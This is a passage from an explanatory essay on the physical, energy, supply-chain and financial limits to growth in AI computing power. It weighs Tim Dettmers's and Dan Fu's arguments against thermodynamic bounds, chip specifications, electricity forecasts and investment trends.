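20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years

Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, objects to such claims in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that exponential growth in the physical world always ends, and that Moore's law will end too because nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom. This is a good reason to reject Kurzweil's total, half of which comes from the final decade, but the amount of progress left depends on when the growth ends. If the doubling stopped after 50 years and the rate then held steady, the century would still bring about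 2,200 years of progress, which is a ninth of what Kurzweil predicted but too much to call incremental.

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, another physicist, Dan Roberts, complains that extreme scenarios about AI consider what is logically possible but not what is physically possible. He asks whether some computers would become black holes "before they become gods". Such a limit must exist, but it is far too remote to support a forecast for 2027.

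### Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers published his essay, the computer scientist Dan Fu answered with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, at Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference, or running a model after training, often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and closer cooperation between programmers and chip designers could raise performance roughly another tenfold.

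Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would be a useful fivefold gain, but it would match only one year's growth in training compute. It is also the kind of gain Dettmers calls a one-off, because utilization cannot exceed 100%.

Inference seems to leave more room for improvement, but the low figure there partly supports Dettmers. Suppose a model has 100 billion internal numbers of one byte each, and a chip reads 5 trillion bytes per second. The chip has to read all the numbers to produce each word or part of a word, which takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle 99% of the time, however efficiently the software does the arithmetic. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the model's numbers once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own data, which takes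 up memory and time.

SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* makes the same point, and suggests that the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a fairer measure for generating text. It also offers evidence for Fu's argument. On one AMD chip, the output from a new DeepSeek model rose 110-fold in 26 days as the software improved. Most of that gain must reflect how badly the first version ran, so we shouldn't expect another as large. Still, anyone who judged the chip by its first-day performance would have greatly underestimated it.

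Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware, because companies have to build a data centre and then spend months training a model in it. The models of 2025 were therefore trained on older chips, and the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips each, had barely begun to affect the models that people could use. This weakens Dettmers's complaint that scaling brought unimpressive gains in 2025. Models did improve greatly in 2026, but better training methods also contributed, and their effect is hard to separate from that of newer chips.

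Bigger clusters don't guarantee better models either. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who supported a huge training run at the time, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. The resulting model "wasn't very good", and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. Lockwood concludes that giant training runs on giant machines are not worth what they cost. The failure supports Dettmers on scaling, but AI kept improving afterward, so it hardly shows that progress as a whole was about to stall.

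### What Dettmers and Fu agree on

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about how much more performance engineers could get out of hardware, but they agreed that AI makes a difference by being useful and spreading through the economy, and that agents were already worth using if people gave them clear tasks and checked the results. Fu said agents could now help even with writing kernels, which he considered some of the hardest programming. Dettmers wrote that month that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

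He had also spent more than 100 hours building agents to sort his email and draft replies, then timed himself and found that using ordinary Gmail was faster. The agents could write the drafts, but he still had to find, read and correct them.

Another of his projects shows what filling gaps can mean. In 2024 he took a small, freely available model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test. It kept miscopying the names of functions, so he added a search that replaced each wrong name with the one that was probably correct, and its score rose to 7%. Making sure that it finished its commands properly raised the score to 14%, and further fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time. This did not extend the frontier, since a better model already existed, but it made a small, free model far more useful without the exponential resources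 that his slogan implies.

Filling gaps may be enough to provide cheap solutions. Oral rehydration needed no advanced technology, and a machine that found ten more treatments like it would do a great deal of good, even if Dettmers is right that AI will never improve itself explosively. People would still have to put the treatments to use, as he and Fu both emphasise. More than half a century after doctors showed that oral rehydration works, many children with severe diarrhoea still don't get it.

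## How far today's computers are from the limits of physics

Fu hopes for another tenfold gain in performance, and Dettmers expects much less. The limits of physics allow a far larger gain than even Fu hopes for, though engineers may never achieve most of it.

### The heat from erasing a bit

The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release. It is named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. We can work out its value by imagining a box with a single gas molecule in it. The molecule represents one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started, which we can do by pushing a piston in from the right to the middle of the box.

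A molecule in a volume V at temperature T pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

work = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

If the piston moves slowly, the molecule stays at the temperature of its surroundings and ends up with the same energy as before. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to

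1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

No method of erasing a bit can get below this limit, because erasure turns two possible states into one. That lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the memory by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) dates the first experimental confirmation of Landauer's limit to 2012. Physicists used lasers to move a microscopic bead between two positions, and the heat from each erasure fell towards kT ln 2 as they slowed the process.

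One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson and colleagues convert this to FLOP by considering an operation on 8-bit numbers. It takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits, and they allow a couple more for intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Comparing that with today's 10¹³ gives their 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for today's chips still holds in 2026. NVIDIA lists 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre. Their combined peak is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and twice that on 4-bit numbers, or 7 × 10¹² and 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. On 16-bit numbers the same GPUs reach only 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so much of their efficiency comes from storing numbers less precisely, as Dettmers says.

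An ordinary chip can't run at the Landauer limit, because the random thermal motion of atoms and electrons would flip its bits too often. The chance that this motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which makes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities for an error every second. A barrier of 60 kT would cut the errors to about one every nine days. But 60 kT is 87 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary chip turns all of it into heat at every switch. The need for reliability alone therefore rules out about two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude, unless engineers find a way to recover the energy.

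### What limits today's transistors

Nearly all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that such chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for precision. Davidson and colleagues rounded this to two orders of magnitude to get their hundredfold figure for current chip technology.

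The estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = n × Q + n × C × L × V²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy one transistor uses to switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. If we take the middle value of every range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP.

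The wires are hard to improve. Their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and better insulation could reduce it only about fourfold. Lowering the voltage would help more, because the energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. A drop from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut that energy twelvefold.

A transistor at room temperature needs at least 0.06 volts for every tenfold change in current. At 0.036 volts, the theoretical minimum, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, so errors would be very common. Some engineers think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum.

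Ho and colleagues give a wide range for their estimate, from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation either side. More recent work points to the lower end. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) uses a minimum energy of about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, which follows from the 0.5-volt minimum. This is ten times the highest value that Ho and colleagues considered. With 300 switches per operation, it would leave room for only a 24-fold gain over Rubin's 4-bit figure.

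GPUs were doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years when Ho and colleagues wrote, and at that pace they would reach the 207-fold limit in about 21 years. Manufacturing has since shown signs of slowing. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that a new IBM process makes chips up to 70% more efficient than the one IBM announced in 2021. If manufacturing alone had to supply the gain at that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 50 years. Slow progress means slower growth in compute, but it also means the limit will not constrain chips for a long time.

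### The energy cost of moving data

All these figures are open to Dettmers's objection about the cost of moving data, which the Landauer limit ignores. Ho and colleagues list typical costs in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it. Reading a single bit takes nearly 2 billion times the Landauer limit.

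The 207-fold estimate is based mainly on the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy needed to move data the longer distance to and from memory. If a computer uses half its energy for arithmetic and half for moving that data, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would only double its efficiency. For the whole computer to become 207 times more efficient, moving data to and from memory would have to become more efficient by the same factor.

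Physics allows computers to move data with far less energy than they use now. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) gives the minimum energy for sending a bit through a noisy channel as kT ln 2, the same as for erasing one, and the formula doesn't include distance. Today's computers use more because they charge long wires at high voltages. Engineers can shorten the wires by putting memory closer to the processor, or replace some of them with optical links. Programmers can also reuse each number more often after fetching it. If a program uses a number 1,000 times, the fetch adds only 80 femtojoules per operation, about half the energy of the arithmetic.

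Some programs can't reuse their data like that, and some of the hardware may prove too difficult to build. Markov gives examples of engineers doing both worse and better than people expected. The industry once forecast 10 gigahertz for a generation of processors that ended up running at 3 to 4, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been too hard to cool. But manufacturers using laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres did better than expected. Optics seemed to prevent them from printing features smaller than about 69 nanometres, and they got down to 14 by adjusting the patterns to allow for the blur.

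Markov argues that many supposed limits are either too loose to matter or possible to get around. Anyone who forecasts a stall has to identify the obstacle and explain why engineers won't find a way past it.

### What a brain does on 20 watts

The brain is good evidence that moving data need not take so much energy. It uses 20 watts in total, including for the signals between neurons. It stores much of what it has learned in the same connections that process its signals, so it doesn't have to fetch that information from a separate memory.

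How efficient this makes the brain depends on how much computation it does, which nobody knows. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. An estimate based on how neurons work gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Dividing by 20 watts gives the efficiency:

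| FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Worse than a Rubin data centre |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | About seven times better than Rubin on 8-bit numbers |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | About the estimated limit for CMOS |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Slightly beyond the Landauer limit at 10 erasures per FLOP |

The last row uses Dettmers's 2015 estimate. If the brain did that many ordinary operations, it would exceed the limit. A computer running the brain's algorithms might have to do more work than the brain does, but then the figure reflects the inefficiency of the simulation more than what intelligence requires.

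A single Rubin GPU already does 17 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate of what is needed to match the brain, but it uses about 125 times as much power as the brain does. The brain therefore shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on very little energy, but not how much more energy a superintelligence would need.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The computer keeps the answer, 4, but that answer could also have come from adding 1 and 3. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step.

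One building block for such a computer is the Toffoli gate, which takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as 1 exactly when both of the others are 1, so the gate has computed a logical AND. Passing the three bits through the gate again restores the original values. Toffoli gates can carry out any computation, given enough spare bits that start with known values.

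A long calculation leaves many intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would generate heat. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory returns to its starting state. This takes about twice as long, but in principle the computer need not generate any minimum amount of heat.

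A CMOS switch uses about a million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool for designing reversible circuits. When an ordinary circuit overwrites a bit, it turns all the electrical energy that was holding the bit into heat. A reversible circuit can return most of this energy to the power supply. Avoiding erasure could therefore save much more than kT ln 2 per bit, even on chips that are still far from the Landauer limit.

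To recover the energy, the circuit has to change its voltages gradually, because a sudden change wastes energy as heat. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost in each operation. The chip then does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. As Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples, two of these slower chips would do as many operations per second as one at full speed, using half the power.

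They would also cost twice as much to buy. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that running it for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. Buying a second chip for another $30,000 would save $1,500 of that electricity. A second chip is a better buy when power is scarce or chips are cheap, and much of the price of an H100 is profit for the seller. Even so, a thousandfold saving by this method would take about a thousand times as many chips, each running a thousand times more slowly.

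Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. In August 2025, Vaire tested a chip that used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is a 1.4-fold gain in energy efficiency, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on the company's first chip was deliberately simple and the second would aim for competitive performance. Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

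Past attempts are a reason for more caution. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made test chips of this general kind. Many of the chips worked, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the coils that store the recovered energy between steps, because they lose too much of it. Superconducting coils would lose less, but a chip as powerful as Nvidia's B200, the generation before Rubin, would need hundreds of layers of them.

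Superconductors also need extreme cold, and cooling them takes energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the least energy physics allows. It works at −269°C, or about 4 kelvin, where that minimum, the Landauer limit, is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300. Adding the original joule makes 75, so cooling a computer can't get around the limit. Real refrigerators need several times as much work, which would put the memory bit at about 22 times the room-temperature limit. That is still far better than a transistor, though the figure is for a single bit rather than a whole computer.

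Loss proposes storing bits in the spins of electric charges instead. In simulations, a gate of this kind at 4 kelvin could use less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation, because it erases nothing. Nobody has built one, and each operation would take 172 nanoseconds, or about 300 clock cycles on an H100.

### Speed, memory and distance

Other limits would remain even if a computer gave off no heat at all. Lloyd applied them to an imaginary "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre:

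| Limit | What it restricts | Value for the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin | Operations per second for a given energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bremermann | Bits per second for a given energy | About 10⁵⁰ |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored in a given space with a given energy | About 10⁴² |

The first limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state into a clearly different one, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd took E to be all the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc². The Bremermann limit is an earlier, similar result, and critics have disputed its derivation. The Bekenstein limit is looser than the others, and Lloyd calculated that the laptop could store only about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

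To reach these values, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atom could still do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Markov reports that calculations based on such bounds allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 to 600 years, but he considers the bounds too loose to affect any practical computer.

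The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. Light travels 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock, and signals in wires are slower, so a large computer can't work as a single fast processor. Markov describes a 1988 result on how much this limits parallel computing. In t ticks, a signal can reach a number of processors that grows with t³, and each can do at most t steps, so the whole machine can do at most around t⁴ useful steps. If a job uses all of this capacity, a job with 10,000 times as many steps will take at least ten times as long, however many processors the machine has.

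Heat limits how closely chips can be packed to shorten the distances between them. A cube of chips that is twice as wide holds eight times as many chips but has only four times the surface through which to cool them. More efficient chips could sit closer together without overheating. Distance and heat don't prevent a superintelligence from running on a computer the size of a building, but they favour many processors working on separate parts of a problem over one enormous mind that thinks very quickly.

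### Energy from the Earth and the sun

Total compute depends on the chips' energy supply as well as their efficiency. Davidson and colleagues estimated in February 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, which they describe as about five orders of magnitude. Collecting the sun's whole output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

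The first of these figures is already out of date. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so the 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026 could use 1.7% of it by themselves. A hundredfold increase from that level would take more electricity than the world now generates. The solar figure is an upper limit. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and 3,000 times that is around a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet, much of which farms and forests need.

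Using all of the sun's energy would require collectors spread around it in space. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers on opposite sides could share results but could hardly work as a single computer. The sun's full output has no bearing on whether AI will find a cure for cancer in the next few decades.

A much smaller increase might be enough to find such solutions. Suppose it takes a thousand times today's compute, with no help from better software. If chips became 200 times more efficient, power use would have to grow only fivefold, from about 2% of the world's present electricity to 10%. On the more pessimistic estimate of a 24-fold gain in efficiency, it would have to grow about 42-fold, to more than 80%. Supplying that much power would require a huge and expensive building programme, but no new physics.

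## How fast compute can grow in practice

To increase compute a thousandfold, companies would have to build the chips, the data centres and the power supply. A simple identity shows what has to grow:

compute = power × FLOP per joule × time

A Rubin data centre does about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre can do at most 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds), though real programs achieve only part of that. The maximum is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

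Data centres' power requirements are growing faster than chips' energy efficiency. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that these requirements have roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the efficiency gain at about 40% a year. Together, these rates would make compute grow 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's more direct estimate, based on chip sales, is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

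The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, partly because developers train for longer. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A three-month run that became 50% longer every year would take 15 months after four years. The leading companies have also been taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once these companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only a little faster than the world's total.

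### When AI would need a tenth of the world's electricity

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% this year. If AI's share is s per cent and its use multiplies by g each year, the wait until it reaches 10% is

years = ln(10 / s) / ln(g / 1.036)

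Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Running at full power for a year, they would use 263 terawatt-hours, or 0.9% of the world's electricity. If their share doubled every year, it would reach 10% in 3.6 years, in the second half of 2029.

Dates based on the IEA's figures are later. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the electricity used by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. In 2030 they would use about as much as all other data centres, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Together, these projections imply that AI-focused data centres used about 160 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.55% of the world's electricity use.

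| Starting share | Yearly growth in AI's use | Year AI reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Epoch AI) | 2-fold, the recent trend in power | 2029 |
| 0.55% (IEA) | 1.5-fold, the growth in 2025 | 2033 |
| 0.55% (IEA) | 1.25-fold, the IEA's projection | 2041 |

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use conflict. Ostrovsky writes that if the trend continues, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, which would be 876 terawatt-hours a year at full power. The IEA's November projection, in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), is about 1,000 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centres combined, up from 485 in 2025.

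Like Epoch AI, the IEA has found that AI data centres are growing fast. Its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the newest ones more than tripled in 18 months, slightly faster than doubling every year. But it expects shortages to slow construction. Its projection for 2025 was accurate, with data centres' total electricity use growing by 17%. The middle row of the table is probably the best guide, because it extrapolates from the electricity AI data centres actually used, rather than from the amount they could draw or the amount the IEA expects them to be able to get.

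### Grid connections and power stations

A company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, by Epoch AI's estimate, but may wait longer for a connection to the grid. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues around the world, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Most of these projects are not data centres, and they include wind farms, solar farms and batteries, some of which would supply power to data centres.

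Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way, according to Ostrovsky. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case some fail. The IEA calculates that such a site has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. The agency expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

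A cheaper option is to use the existing grid better. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so much of their capacity is idle for the rest of the year. If American data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all at peak times, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky. Operators dislike leaving expensive chips idle, but doing so for a few hours a year would cost them much less than waiting years for a connection.

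Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. An H100 costs about ten times as much to buy as to power for five years, so AI companies can afford to outbid most other users. Power shortages will therefore delay data centres more than price them out.

### Packaging, memory and chip factories

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins them with thousands of very short wires. In late 2024, packaging was the scarcest of the three, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. This growth eased the shortage.

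Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three big memory suppliers as effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. Epoch AI and the IEA both expect the shortage to last through 2027. This supports Dettmers's view that memory is the hard part of computing, although the immediate problem is too few factories rather than a physical limit.

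The supply of processors may be the next limit. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies can outbid phone makers for these wafers, but even if they bought every one, they would have only about eight times as many as in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading machines was growing 1.6-fold a year. If the number of wafers AI companies need grows at the same rate, they would need all of them in about four and a half years, and could then get more only from new factories.

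TSMC is building new factories, but slowly. 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on the company's October earnings call, lists nearly 25 projects under construction and $60 billion to $64 billion of investment this year. One newly announced factory will start production in the first half of 2028, so a factory planned today would open too late to make more AI chips in 2027.

### Money

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. For compute to grow 2.5-fold, spending therefore has to grow by

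2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68

or 68% a year. That is close to what is happening. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026.

Worldwide AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Four more years of 68% growth would take it to about $8 trillion, or 6% to 7% of the world's current economic output. AI might earn enough to justify that, but it would have to be replacing a great deal of human work by then. If spending stayed at $1 trillion, the compute sold each year would still grow by 49%, as long as chips kept improving.

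The companies are running out of their own money to invest. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the biggest were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, who became more nervous in the autumn. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November 2026. Reuters attributed the sell-off partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending.

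A fall in share prices doesn't stop work on data centres that are already funded, and customers are still spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a long slump would make it harder to pay for the data centres due to open in 2028 and later. Money is the constraint most likely to end the present growth rate, because a shortage of memory or turbines encourages suppliers to produce more, while a loss of confidence makes everyone invest less at once.

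### Delay within a single training run

Extra chips speed up a training run only if they can share the work, and some of the work has to happen in order. The model processes a batch of text and adjusts its internal numbers before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the data has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out how large a run could get before these delays stopped it from finishing in three months.

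If a model has 100 blocks of layers, with two multiplications per block in each direction, each batch requires 400 multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start work on a chip and send the result to other chips. A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share it.

Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such batches. At 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) each, that makes 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens for every internal number, so the model could have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ of them. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each number:

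6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is about 40,000 times Grok 4's training run. Training becomes less efficient before that, at around 10²⁸ FLOP, because chips then spend more of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Adding chips beyond that point still speeds up the run, but ten times as many might make it only about five times as fast. Faster connections between servers could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

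Engineers could raise the limit in several ways. It is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so cutting every delay to a tenth would allow runs 100 times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could do better than that. Doubling the length of the run to six months would quadruple the limit. Developers could also make models wider and shallower, with fewer layers to pass through in order, though there is little research on how much less capable this would make them.

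Larger batches might help most. Each batch provides an estimate of how to correct the model, and once that estimate is precise, adding more text to the batch helps little. As models improve, it takes more text to identify their remaining mistakes, so the useful batch size grows, but researchers disagree about how fast. On the most optimistic assumptions, the delay limit would rise to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would need more energy than the world uses in a year. The delay limit might therefore constrain training runs in the early 2030s, or it might never matter.

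The speed of light complicates one solution to the power shortage, which is to spread a training run across distant sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 700 kilometres in 3.6 milliseconds, so these sites could not exchange results that often. Spreading out works for runs well below the limit, where each batch takes much longer.

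None of this restricts how many copies of a finished model can run at once. A million copies looking for new drugs don't need to exchange data every few milliseconds, so the delay limit affects how capable a single model can become far more than how much work AI can do in total.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where they wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection or win over local residents. A satellite in the right orbit is above the clouds and almost always in sunlight, so it hardly needs batteries. Google, which announced a research project called Suncatcher in November 2025, estimates that a solar panel there could produce up to eight times as much energy as on the ground.

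Satellites are hard to cool because, in a vacuum, they can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at 27°C that radiates from both sides loses about 830 watts per square metre. One gigawatt of chips would need 1.2 square kilometres of such panels, as well as about 3 square kilometres of solar cells. Radiation in space also damages electronics, and technicians can't easily replace a failed chip.

The main weakness of orbital data centers is their cost. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips. At about $1,500 a kilogram, a typical estimate for a large rocket in recent years, launching it costs $15,000 per kilowatt. Five years of electricity on the ground costs about $3,000 per kilowatt at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Google thinks launch prices might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the launch cost to $2,000 per kilowatt, roughly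 comparable to the cost of electricity on the ground. But the chips would still cost many times more than either, and moving them to orbit would not relieve the shortages of memory and processors.

Data centres in orbit are far smaller than those on Earth. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, while the largest data centre on the ground has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Orbital data centres could matter in the late 2030s if rockets become much cheaper and power on Earth remains scarce, but they are unlikely to change how much compute AI has by 2030.

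### Dettmers's forecasts against the chips of 2026

Dettmers's claim that chips have stopped improving is now easier to check. The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare the H100 with Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026. The power figures, 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2.5 per Rubin chip, include an allowance for cooling and the rest of the data centre.

| For each joule | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
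|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.3-fold |
| 8-bit FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 5-fold |
| Bytes read from memory | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁹ | 3.7-fold |

The 16-bit row is the fairest test of Dettmers's argument because it leaves out the gain from storing numbers less precisely. Growth in that row is 23% a year, well below the long-run trend of 40%. Underlying progress has therefore slowed, as Dettmers says, but he is wrong that it has stopped.

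The memory row is stronger evidence against his view, because he considers moving data the real limit. Memory bandwidth per joule improved by 39% a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If data movement were close to a hard limit, one would expect that capacity to grow more slowly than raw compute.

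Dettmers also thought performance per dollar had peaked around 2018, but it has more than tripled since 2023 at the 49% yearly rate. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, which might have seemed to support him, and then a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin.

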